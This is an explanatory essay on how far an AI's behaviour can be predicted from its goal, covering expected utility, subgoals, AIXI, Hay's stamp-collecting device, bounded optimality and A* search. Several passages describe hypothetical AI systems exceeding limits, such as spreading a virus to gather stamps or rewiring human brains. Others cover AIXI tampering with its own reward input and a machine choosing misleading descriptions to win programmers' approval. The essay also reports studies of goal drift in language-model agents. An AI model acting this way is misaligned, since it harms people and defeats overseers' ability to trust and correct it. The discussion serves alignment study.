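# Predicting an AI from its goal alone: exhaustive comparison of outcomes and the effects of heuristic planning

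## What it means to say an AI compares every outcome with one goal

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Its planner is the procedure that uses a goal and a model of the world to choose an action. People who reason about AI often predict an agent's behavior without considering its planner. They work out which action would best serve the agent's goal and predict that the agent will take it. By this reasoning, a program built to win at chess will find the winning move, and a machine built to make paperclips will gather metal.

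Predictions based on an AI's goal alone hold exactly for an exhaustive maximiser, an idealised agent that works out the consequences of every course of action open to it, scores them by a goal that stays the same while it plans and acts, and takes the best. No real system can do this except on very small problems, so how well the predictions hold for a real system depends on what it does instead.

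The prediction relies on more assumptions than it seems to. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists them for the claim that a paperclip-making AI would improve its own intelligence. The AI must be able to forecast what happens if it improves itself and what happens if it doesn't, and it must forecast more paperclips if it does. It must also rank outcomes by their number of paperclips, then output the action with the better forecast. If any of these assumptions is false, the conclusion no longer follows from the goal.

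### The four elements

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, built an ideal decision-maker out of four elements:

- a list of possible outcomes;
- a list of possible actions;
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number;
- a conditional probability function, which gives, for each action, the probability of each outcome.

His example is a man whose sister has flesh-eating pneumonia. The outcomes are that she lives (utility 1) or dies (utility 0), and the actions are to give her penicillin or not. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it with probability 0.3. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probability:

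EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o

Giving penicillin has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The decision-maker picks the action with the highest expected utility and so gives the penicillin.

Utilities represent the whole goal, and probabilities represent all the beliefs. If the brother came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, his choice would change but his utilities would not. Yudkowsky also strictly distinguishes utility, which belongs to outcomes, from expected utility, which belongs to actions. He imagines a philosopher who holds that people care only about their own states of mind. Faced with the example of a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she valued the choice itself, which assigns utility to the act instead of the outcome.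 Someone who allows this can no longer predict anything from a goal, because any behaviour fits some utility function if acts can have utility in themselves.

An "outcome" in this scheme has to include every later consequence relevant to the goal. If saving the sister somehow led to a black hole swallowing the Earth, then "she recovers, and the Earth is destroyed" would be one outcome with one utility.

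### The next state, or everything that follows

A world state is a description of how things are at one moment, complete enough to apply the goal or make the prediction. A transition is the change an action causes from one world state to the next. "Comparing outcomes with a goal" can mean two procedures. In a one-step comparison, the agent applies its goal only to the next world state. In a full-consequence comparison, it scores each transition by everything the transition leads to. The exhaustive maximiser makes the full-consequence comparison.

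A small example shows that the two can differ. A machine makes ten paperclips an hour, and its goal is to have as many as possible at closing time, three hours away. It has the parts for one upgrade, which would take an hour to fit. It would make nothing during that hour and 25 paperclips an hour afterwards.

| Upgrade fitted in | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no hour | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
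| hour 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| hour 2 | 10 | 0 | 25 | 35 |
| hour 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

A machine that makes the one-step comparison chooses to make ten paperclips rather than none. It makes the same choice in each of the next two hours and finishes with 30. The exhaustive maximiser installs the upgrade first and finishes with 50. The one-step machine would never install the upgrade, even with three hundred hours left. Arguments that a goal-directed AI would gather resources or improve itself therefore depend on the full-consequence reading, since those actions bring benefits only later.

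Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, has standard notation for this. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, 2026) uses it to separate an action's immediate reward from its action-value, which is the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. In the workshop, making paperclips in the first hour has an immediate reward of 10 and an action-value of 35, because the best use of the remaining two hours yields another 25. Fitting the upgrade has an immediate reward of 0 and an action-value of 50.

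If an agent already has the correct long-run value of each state it might enter, it can look one step ahead and make the same choice as it would with a complete look-ahead. Practical systems instead use an evaluation function, which estimates how good a state is. Whether a short look-ahead still gives the same choice as a complete one depends on the quality of that estimate.

### Why nobody runs the full comparison

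The workshop has four plans, but an agent with 10 actions available at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ plans. Checking them all at a billion plans per second would take 10¹¹ seconds, or about 3,200 years. Adding one more step would increase that to about 32,000 years.

Chance makes the count far larger. If actions can have more than one result, the agent should compare policies, which are rules that give the action (or the probability of each action) in every situation. Suppose each action has two possible results. A policy that gives a single action for every situation over 20 steps then specifies 1,048,575 separate choices, and there are 10^1,048,575 such policies.

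When different plans lead to the same state, an AI can work out what follows from that state only once. This saves a lot of computation in small worlds, but the number of states also grows very quickly as worlds get larger. Geffner (2013), in *Computational Models of Planning*, gives the example of a world described by 100 yes-or-no facts, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, more than 10³⁰. A computer that generated ten million states a second would need on the order of 10¹⁵ years to generate them all.

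Theorists can define an ideal agent without counting the computation it needs. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that the ideal policy of AIXI, a mathematical model of a universal agent, maximises expected reward without taking the agent's own computation into account. For systems that somebody has to build, *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead assumes that an agent generally cannot compute an optimal policy over all possible futures, and has to produce a course of action that appears adequate given its knowledge and resources.

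Planning is hard in the sense that no planner can solve every problem efficiently, but as Geffner notes, a planner could still solve an unlimited number of problems well. Predicting a system from its goal requires only that the system make the same choice as an exhaustive maximiser, and it may do so without comparing every outcome.

An AI that doesn't compare every outcome may still choose a plan as good as an exhaustive maximiser's, depending on its heuristics, the rules and estimates that save computation when choosing. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who sees that shooting off their own foot is a bad first move and so discards every plan that begins with it. With 10 possible actions at each of 20 steps, this removes 10¹⁹ plans. If none of the discarded plans could have been the best, the rule is a choice-preserving shortcut, and the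 agent still ends up with a plan that good. If one of the discarded plans was better than all the rest, the rule is a choice-changing shortcut.

### Instrumental goals as saved computation

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it expects this to help achieve another goal. The four-element agent has no instrumental goals because its actions lead directly to outcomes, with no intermediate step that could serve as a means.

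They come back once the planner represents how events lead to other events. Suppose some state B tends to lead to the desired result C, however B came about. The planner can then search separately for a way to reach B and a way to get from B to C. Given that a good 20-step plan passes through B at step ten, the planner can replace one search of 10²⁰ plans with two searches of 10¹⁰ each. At a billion plans a second, the two smaller searches take twenty seconds in total, while the single search would take about 3,200 years. However, this works only if B is the right state to pass through.

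Yudkowsky (2001) had worked out a design around this idea some years earlier in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length proposal for building a benevolent AI. He describes subgoals as cached steps between decisions and the top-level goal, which he calls the supergoal. With enough computing power, he argues, one could delete every subgoal and judge each action directly by how far it is expected to fulfil the supergoal.

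A subgoal is desirable only for its predicted contribution to the supergoal, which he calls "leads-to-supergoal-ness". In his example, doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing it is worth 8.94, so A's desirability is the difference, 14.81. An event E with an 83% chance of leading to A then has a desirability of 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If a change further up the chain reduces A's advantage to 10.06, E's desirability falls to 8.35, because E has no value of its own.

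Instrumental value can also fail to pass down a chain. C may usually lead to B, and B usually to A, while C never leads to A, in which case C should inherit no value. In the 2007 essay's example, someone who wants to drive to the shop needs to get into the car. Tearing the door off with a steam shovel would get them in, but nobody does it, because "get into the car" is shorthand for something more specific. Yudkowsky borrows a programmers' term and calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", meaning that the planner sometimes has to discard the stored value and compute the real expected utility again.

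A goal system should work this way, but a given system may or may not recompute the value of its subgoals. The standard example is a trip to buy chocolate. You want chocolate and the supermarket has some. You can drive there, but driving needs the car and the car needs keys, so you pocket your keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate at the supermarket. The trip, the car and the keys all lose their value at once, so you put the keys back. An agent that had stored "drive to the supermarket" as a goal, and never checked whether it still served the goal of getting chocolate, would drive there anyway.

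The workshop machine could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it decides to fit the upgrade, but an urgent order keeps it making paperclips for two hours before it returns to that stored subgoal. It finishes with 20 paperclips, the worst total in the table.

In *Lost Purposes*, also from 2007, Yudkowsky doubts that individual people often make this mistake with plans they devised themselves. He thinks organisations are more prone to it, because they pay for what they can measure now. His example is a Soviet shoe factory that beat its quota by producing large numbers of tiny shoes.

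Language-model agents have shown something similar. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The models' lasting goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they held, but they were instructed to pursue profit first, as a means to that end, and to switch back once they had met a set target. All four drifted more from the lasting goal after longer periods of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 trading periods, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64. The models' most common failure was not selling their shares in polluting companies.

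Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test on models from 2025 with the two goals swapped. The newer models consistently noticed when the temporary phase had ended, though Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had trouble acting on the change. The researchers also had models take over a run from GPT-4o mini, which had kept pursuing the old goal. After a long temporary phase, most models put new money into the right shares but failed to sell the old ones.

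It's less clear that these agents were holding on to a stored subgoal in the sense of the chocolate example. When Arike and colleagues replaced the agents' earlier messages with random sentences, the models strayed further as the amount of random text increased. This is some evidence that models continue whatever pattern fills their transcript, although the researchers call it only suggestive. The agents were also given the subgoal in their instructions and didn't derive it by planning.

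### Simon's case for ignoring the mechanism

Predicting behaviour from a goal often works, even if real planners are full of shortcuts and stale subgoals. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, explained why in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996). He divides any adapted thing into an inner environment, its own make-up, and an outer environment, its surroundings. When the inner environment suits the outer one, an observer can often predict behaviour from the goal and the surroundings alone. For example, someone who sees a snowy landscape can guess that the animals there will be white while knowing little of their biology. An economist can often predict how a profit-maximising firm will change its prices when the government taxes its product, without knowing how the firm makes decisions.

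The shortcut is legitimate because different mechanisms can do the same job. For example, a weight-driven clock and a battery-driven clock both tell the time.

Simon notes, however, that a design often meets its objective only approximately, and the properties of the inner system then "show through". His example is an electric motor whose controller is meant to reverse it quickly. When the task is easy, an observer learns only what the task is. When the task requires a faster reversal than the motor can manage, the observer starts to learn how the motor is built. Similarly, a bridge behaves as a level road surface, and the properties of its materials become visible only when traffic overloads it.

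An AI's success on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence of how it plans. An exhaustive maximiser and a crude rule of thumb behave the same wherever the rule happens to be right. Arbital gives the example of a system that learned to play the video game Pong by repeating whatever won before. It may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, but "it moves there because that wins" predicts it well as long as the game stays the same. Natural selection also produces organisms that act as if someone had planned for reproduction, and the difference from real planning appeared when humans began to use birth control.

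Simon's argument also supports some predictions better than others. Someone facing a much stronger chess player can be confident that the player will win and still have no idea what the next move will be. It is possible to predict the result while knowing little about the planner, but predicting a particular action usually requires knowing more.

### What counts as a departure

A departure is a difference between what a system does and what an exhaustive maximiser with the same goal and beliefs would do. The comparison keeps the goal and beliefs the same because a surprising action can result from either of them rather than from the system's planning.

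Yudkowsky's 2001 book gives examples involving a sponge. A mind whose goal is a wet sponge, and which knows that water wets things, puts the sponge in water. A mind with the same goal that believes fire makes sponges wet sets it on fire. A mind whose goal is a burnt sponge, and which believes that water burns sponges, puts it in water. None of these is a departure, because each mind takes the best action given its goal and beliefs. It would be a departure if a mind whose goal was a wet sponge, and which knew that water would wet it, left the sponge dry because its planner never considered water.

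Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses a delivery drone to draw the same distinction. The drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. If its goal is harmless but its map marks a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic, even if its planning is flawless.

An observer often can't tell from behaviour alone which explanation is right. Suppose the workshop machine makes paperclips in the first hour instead of installing the upgrade parts. It may look only one hour ahead, which would be a departure from comparing every outcome. It may falsely believe that the parts are broken. Or the observer may have the goal wrong, and the machine's score may count only the first hour's output. To tell these explanations apart, the observer has to change something, for example by showing the machine that the parts work and seeing whether it then installs them.

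A fixed rule can do better in practice than a perfect comparison of outcomes made with an incomplete model, so departing from such a comparison isn't always a mistake. Yudkowsky describes a traveller who always leaves for the airport thirty minutes early, even on days when the extra time looks wasted. On those days the traveller's explicit forecast favours leaving later, but it omits things like a twisted ankle in the terminal, and missing the flight is much worse than losing half an hour.

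Researchers use different measures of departure. Qian and colleagues subtract the action-value of the action taken from that of the best action, then add up these losses over time. The one-step machine in the workshop loses 15 paperclips in the first hour, 5 in the second and none in the third, for a total of 20, which is the whole gap between 30 and 50. Because Qian and colleagues use true values, an agent misled by a bad map also incurs a loss, though they acknowledge that such an agent may be rational relative to its own beliefs.

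*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) instead evaluates an AI's choices by the AI's own model of the world, and assumes that the AI reliably rules out an option only if another is better by more than a set margin. With a margin of 10 paperclips, one can predict that the workshop machine will fit the upgrade first, because that option leads by 15, but with a margin of 20 one can't. *General agents contain world models* (2025) limits how much more often an agent may fail than an optimal one, but only for goals up to a certain depth, so an agent can meet this standard and still fail at any deeper goal.

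## The stamp-collecting device: a planner with unlimited computation

Nick Hay, an AI researcher, described an exhaustive maximiser as a machine in a short post from 2007, "The Stamp Collecting Device". In the story, a keen stamp collector who also likes AI builds a device to enlarge the collection. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, a biographical page, quotes the design:

1. The device runs for one year. It has an internet connection, through which it sends and receives packets, the small blocks of data that make up internet traffic.
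2. It has a model of the universe. The model gives the probability of each state of the world, predicts which packets will arrive and simulates the effects of packets the device might send.
3. For every possible sequence of packets, the model works out the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected.
4. The device sends the sequence that leads to the most stamps.

An internet packet usually holds up to 1,500 bytes, so the first packet alone could have more than 10³⁶⁰⁰ different contents. The device considers each of these, along with every sequence of packets that could follow it.

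In Hay's story, the owner switches the device on and the world ends up full of stamps. Hay expects readers to object that infecting the internet to get stamps seems stupid, and that the device would surely realise the collector never wanted this, or would be content with 170,000 stamps. He answers that the device's complete design is known and includes no step for considering such questions. People who raise them are reasoning by analogy with a human collector.

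The four steps show that he is right. The model covers the whole universe, so it includes the collector and correctly predicts the collector's horror. But the third step counts only stamps, so this prediction has no effect on the choice. To settle for 170,000 stamps, the device would need a threshold, and the design has none. A planner with a threshold would stop at a solution that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. A threshold still wouldn't make the device safe, because the first sequence it found that reached 170,000 stamps might involve sending a virus, depending on its search order.

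*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) makes a similar point with a company that tells its AI to maximise profits. Most people given that instruction would balance it against norms such as not stealing. The AI would consider the law only because penalties reduce profits, and would break it wherever it could escape the penalties. The stamp collector reached a wider audience through Computerphile's video *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2015), in which Rob Miles uses it to warn against assuming that general AI will resemble human intelligence.

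From the goal alone, we can predict only that no other sequence of packets would lead to more stamps than the one the device sends. Predicting the virus requires a further guess about the world. If nothing sent over the internet could produce more stamps than bidding at auctions, the device would bid at auctions. The prediction also depends on what the device counts. Because it counts stamps in the final state, a fire that destroyed them all the next day would not affect its choice.

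Hay's sketch also leaves out the fact that a fixed sequence of packets can't respond to replies. Suppose a seller sends a buyer a random four-digit code and will release 1,000 stamps if the buyer returns it, with one attempt allowed. If the model can't predict the code, the best fixed sequence gets an average of 0.1 stamps, while a policy of reading the code and sending it back gets 1,000.

### Stamps or the counter

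*The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) argues that such a machine can pursue actual stamps even though it only ever has access to its own model. In the story, a robot always picks whichever option it predicts will leave it with the most stamps. Some philosophers discover that it sees the world only through sensors, and wrongly conclude that it must be maximising a stamp counter inside its head.

Soares finds two mistakes in this. The first is to imagine a little person inside the robot who can reach the counter but not the stamps. The program has no privileged access to either, since the counter is also a physical thing that its actions may or may not change. The second is to say "it chooses what raises the counter", which explains one choice by another. A real explanation would describe how the program builds a model from sensor data, predicts the number of stamps after each action and outputs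 the action with the highest prediction.

Soares accepts that someone could build a robot that maximises its counter. It would be a different machine, and an observer could tell the two apart by offering to change the counter directly. Suppose a robot has 100 stamps and three options:

| Action | Stamps held afterwards | Counter reading afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | 100 | 100 |
| trade for ten stamps | 110 | 110 |
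| overwrite the counter | 100 | 1,000,000 |

A robot that scores outcomes by predicted stamps makes the trade, while one that scores them by the predicted counter reading overwrites the counter. If overwriting the counter were not an option, the two robots would behave identically. In the story, the robot refuses to have its counter changed, and the philosophers save their theory by deciding that refusing must be worth a lot of "stampyness". Like the philosopher in the example of the mother and the truck, they assign utility to the act instead of the outcome.

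Hay's device counts the stamps in the state of the world it predicts, so it would make the trade. The best-known mathematical version of a planner with unlimited computation has a different kind of goal.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced the agent AIXI in 2000. At each step it sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The environment is unknown, so AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing what it receives. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the environment as a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) that reads the agent's actions from one tape and writes observations and rewards on another.

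AIXI chooses its action at step k by this rule:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × w

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The symbols have these meanings:

- a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at the step given by the subscript, and m is the last step;
- U is a universal Turing machine, which can run any program;
- q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits;
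- w is the total weight of the programs that would produce exactly this series of observations and rewards in response to these actions;
- the square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end;
- each Σ adds up the possible observations and rewards at a step, and each max picks the best action at that step;
- "arg max" means the action that gives the maximum, which is the one AIXI takes.

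Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI discards any program that contradicts what it has already seen. The max and Σ signs in its formula alternate, so later actions can depend on earlier observations. AIXI therefore compares policies, and would return the seller's code.

Suppose one step remains and two programs still fit the past. The first is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for action A and 0 for B. The second is 12 bits long and gives 0 for A and 5 for B. The shorter program has four times the weight, so A scores 4 × 1 = 4, B scores 1 × 5 = 5, and AIXI chooses B. If the second program were one bit longer, A would score 8 and B would score 5, so AIXI would choose A.

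*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though it doesn't get the highest reward in every environment. The same average is a proposed measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition.

The rule does not refer to stamps or anything else outside AIXI's input. As *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* points out, AIXI can optimise only the input it receives, and would tamper with its input channel if it had the chance. If its owner gave it one unit of reward per stamp, AIXI would collect stamps only as long as that was the best way to get reward. Predicting its behaviour from the owner's goal would therefore mean using the wrong goal.

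Changing the goal is difficult. One proposal replaces the sum of rewards with a utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations, but this utility still covers only what the agent observes. Hibbard argues that an agent can avoid deluding itself if its utility function applies to its learned model of the environment, which brings the design closer to Hay's.

A general utility function can also leave the agent without a best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore requires the utility function to be continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future can make only a small difference. For example, suppose a button gives a utility of 1 − 1/n if the agent first presses it at step n, and 0 if the agent never presses it. Pressing it one step later would always give more, but waiting forever gives nothing, so even an agent with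 unlimited computation has no best plan to find. Hibbard prefers to define AI using only finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. If there is a fixed last step, the agent presses the button at that step.

### Approximations of AIXI

No computer can run AIXI, because calculating w requires knowing what every program outputs, and no general method can identify the programs that run forever without producing anything more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a computer can approximate AIXI's weighted mixture of environments from below, with increasingly accurate estimates. It cannot approximate AIXI's choices in this way.

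This is a problem when the world contains a second AIXI, because AIXI considers only environments that a computer can approximate in this way, and one that includes another AIXI may not be among them. AIXI's predictions then need not converge on the truth, and two such agents may never reach even an approximate equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy. Hay's story avoids the problem by putting only one device in the world and assuming that its model is good.

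Hutter also defined AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t units of time per step, and it accepts a program's estimate of its own future reward only if there is a proof that the estimate isn't too high. Choosing one action takes time on the order of t × 2ˡ. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, and t is a millionth of a second, each action takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

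In 2011, Joel Veness and colleagues built a much more practical approximation of AIXI, called MC-AIXI-CTW. It replaces the set of all programs with models that predict the next bit of input from a limited number of recent bits, and it averages over these models efficiently using context tree weighting. Instead of comparing all futures, it uses Monte Carlo search, which samples possible futures at random and concentrates on promising actions. The agent learned simple games from experience, without being given the rules, including Pac-Man, noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and some small mazes (forum post, *A Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*).

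Both replacements can change which action the agent chooses. The restricted models can miss a pattern that a short program would capture, and the random sample can miss the best action. So although the agent's success shows that the design can be scaled down to something useful, it's little evidence that the scaled-down agent would choose as AIXI does in a richer world.

### A bad prior

AIXI's initial weights are its prior, or its beliefs before it has observed anything. They depend on the universal machine U, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Hutter's theory allows any universal machine, and the choice can greatly change AIXI's behavior. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, there is a prior under which AIXI follows that policy for as long as the policy's expected future reward stays above some small amount.

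The construction gives high weight to environments that punish disobedience. Suppose AIXI gets a reward of 0.1 per step for sitting still and would get 1 per step if it worked. Its prior assigns probability 0.95 to a world in which doing anything but sitting still brings zero reward forever. Working then has an expected reward of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 per step, which is less than 0.1, so AIXI sits still. It never finds out that it was wrong, because both worlds look the same to an agent that sits still.

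Leike and Hutter also proved that an AIXI with such a prior can get close to the lowest possible Legg-Hutter score when someone measures it with a different universal machine. The priors in these proofs are contrived, and nobody has suggested that a sensible designer would choose one. But the proofs show that unlimited search and a known goal aren't enough to determine behaviour. The idle AIXI is still an exhaustive maximiser, because it makes the best choice given its beliefs. A stamp-collecting device with a similar prior might never send a packet.

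### Loosemore's objection

Richard Loosemore (2014) thinks the whole family of scenarios is incoherent. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* discusses an AI that aims to maximise human happiness and decides to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. He writes that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed this, and he finds it odd to call a machine superintelligent for reaching the same conclusion.

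Loosemore traces the scenarios to one type of design, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge in symbols with clear meanings, keeps explicit goal statements and maximises expected utility. He argues that people who imagine such a machine also assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the machine, once it has reached a conclusion, never considers that its reasoning may have gone wrong. But an intelligent machine would know that its concepts fit the world imperfectly, that its probabilities contain errors, and that its conclusions can depend on where it had to cut its searches short. The scenarios work only if the machine answers "I don't care" when its programmers protest that its plan must result from a design error. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could tolerate this contradiction, and that the machine would probably change itself to become safe.

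Critics replied that there is no contradiction. The machine can doubt every belief it has, listen to the programmers and correctly conclude that they regard its goal as a mistake, but the plan that produces the most stamps still scores highest. For the machine to count their protest as a reason to stop, its design would have to make the protest relevant to the score.

Loosemore suggests adding code that compares the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had also considered such a check, and thought it a very good idea but not a complete solution. If the machine aims to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code, rewiring their brains might satisfy them more than any change to the code. Loosemore asks why a machine that must consult people before acting would rewire their brains before consulting them.

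I think both are right about different designs.

A machine scored partly on the programmers' approval can trade that approval for gains elsewhere in the score, or manufacture it. Requiring the machine to ask before every action prevents it from skipping the request, even when skipping would be more efficient. But somebody still has to describe the plan to the programmers in terms they understand, and a machine that chooses descriptions by how likely they are to be approved may choose misleading ones.

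Loosemore's argument is stronger against practical planners than against Hay's device, which never cuts a search short. For a practical planner, a protest can be evidence that the plan won't even achieve the stated goal, perhaps because its model misclassifies something else as stamps. Designers can also have the machine learn its goal. Hibbard proposes learning human values statistically, and a protest would then be evidence about what the machine should maximise.

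Loosemore prefers a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many simple units adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints as well as they can. Its goals would be spread across the system, so no single badly worded statement could determine what it does. He counts about seven billion humans as working examples, and no human-level machines of the logical type. Some humans commit murder, so these examples don't show that the design is safe, but they do give a reason not to treat the stamp-collecting device as a model of every possible AI. Today's language models are neural networks whose individual units mostly lack clear meanings, and in that respect they are closer to Loosemore's swarm.

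### The best program for a given machine

Hay's device and AIXI both get their answers without spending any time on them. In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argued that this makes perfect rationality a poor target for AI, because no program can meet it in any non-trivial environment. They compare four standards:

- A perfectly rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility at every instant.
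- A calculatively rational agent eventually produces the action that was best when it started thinking. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
- A metalevel rational agent chooses the best combination of computation and action for each decision. Choosing the computation also takes time, and is often harder than the original problem.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on its particular machine in its particular environment.

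In symbols, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = arg max V(l, M, E), taken over every program l that machine M can run,

where E is the environment and V is the value of what happens when M runs l in E. The time spent thinking counts automatically, since the world carries on while the program runs.

Suppose a device bids in 1,000 auctions for one stamp each, and each auction closes after ten seconds. A thorough program always finds the winning bid but needs 60 seconds, so it wins nothing. A quick rule takes two seconds, finds the winning bid 70% of the time and wins 700 stamps. A third program spends nine seconds choosing a method and then runs the quick rule, so it finishes after 11 seconds and also wins nothing. The quick rule is best on this machine, but on one ten times faster, the thorough program takes six seconds and wins all 1,000 stamps. Predicting the device's behaviour therefore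 requires knowing the machine's speed as well as the goal.

The quick rule loses 300 auctions that an exhaustive maximiser would win, but no other program does better on the slow machine. Russell and Subramanian optimise programs because those are what designers control.

Limits on computation can also change the kind of behaviour to expect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. If players with unlimited computation know how many rounds they will play, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Constant defection is the only equilibrium. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem of Abraham Neyman that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine with limited memory, whose number of internal states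 is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Someone who predicted the limited players' behaviour from the unlimited case could be wrong in almost every round.

Bounded optimality is also an idealisation, because someone has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian show how to do this for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as their example. They also define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which a program meets, roughly, if a fixed increase in the machine's speed would let it match the best program. For a large AI system, nobody can list the possible programs, let alone show that training has found the best one.

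### Putting a price on computation

Recent work on AI agents mostly returns to the question of when a single computation is worth doing. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of a computation in the standard way, as the expected improvement in the decision minus the loss from deliberating.

Suppose seller A will certainly deliver 100 stamps, while seller B is equally likely to deliver 160 or 20. Without checking, the device should choose A, because B's average is 90. If it first works out what B will deliver, it can choose B's 160 half the time and A's 100 otherwise, for an average of 130. Checking therefore gains 30 stamps on average, so the device should check if doing so means losing 10 stamps, but not if it means losing 40.

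The cost of gathering information may change while the agent is thinking. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) criticises earlier methods for typically treating it as a fixed number. In its model of agents that query outside tools, the cost rises with network congestion and delay. The same check on seller B could then be worthwhile at noon and wasteful a minute later, so predicting which seller the device picks would require knowing how busy the network was.

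Thinking and acting can also overlap. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), which studies agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that an agent may have to interact with its environment to get an observation, and that a tool may both return information and carry out actions. Hay's device keeps thinking and acting separate by simulating everything before it sends a packet. A real stamp buyer that queries a seller's website while planning is already sending packets.

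*From Grind to Grasp* compares systems by their "grasp", the performance each can reach with different amounts of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. One system may do better with little computation and another with a lot, so a ranking based on one amount of computation can be wrong for another. A system with poor grasp can still succeed through "grind", by doing far more work. Hay's device is an extreme case of grind because it succeeds entirely by trying everything.

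A further approach, resource rationality, includes a penalty for thinking in the utility function. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes agents that choose a policy based on both its expected results and the cognitive effort it requires. Under this approach, a device that uses the quick bidding rule may be maximising its utility exactly, even though it loses 300 auctions. However, an observer can explain any poor choice afterwards by assuming that a better one would have taken too much thought. The theory makes predictions only if the observer can measure the effort separately, for example in seconds or computing time, before seeing what the agent does.

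## Route finding: which shortcuts leave the chosen plan unchanged

Navigation software can find the best route across a country without comparing every route. For problems like this, researchers have proved that some computational shortcuts don't make the chosen plan worse, and they have proved limits on how much worse some others can make it.

Their results also cover plans that involve no roads. *Forward Planning*, a section of an AI textbook, treats any plan whose actions have predictable results as a path through a map of world states. Each connection on the map is an action that leads from one state to another, and the path runs from the present state to one that satisfies the goal. If the agent's utility is the negative of the total cost, an exhaustive maximiser picks a lowest-cost path.

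### A* on a small map

An agent wants to travel from S to G as cheaply as possible. The road from S to A costs 1 and the road from A to G costs 5, so the route through A costs 6. The road from S to B costs 3 and the road from B to G costs 1, so the route through B costs 4. The agent discovers these roads only as it searches, but it starts with a heuristic that estimates the remaining cost as 1 from B and 0 from S, A and G.

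Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced a search method called A* (pronounced "A star"). It gives each place n a score:

score(n) = c(n) + h(n)

Here c(n) is the cost of the cheapest way found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the estimated cost from n to the goal. The search then runs as follows:

1. Put the start on a list of places to examine.
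2. Take the place with the lowest score off the list. If the goal ties with another place, take the goal.
3. If this place is the goal, stop and return the route to it.
4. Otherwise, work out what it costs to reach each neighbouring place through this one. If that is the cheapest way yet to reach a neighbour, record it and put the neighbour on the list, even if the search has examined it before. Go back to step 2.

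On the small map, A* examines S first. This puts A on the list with a score of 1 + 0 = 1 and B with a score of 3 + 1 = 4. It then examines A and finds a route to G, which gives G a score of 6. B's score of 4 is lower, so A* examines B next and finds a route that reduces G's score to 4. G now has the lowest score, so A* stops and returns the route through B.

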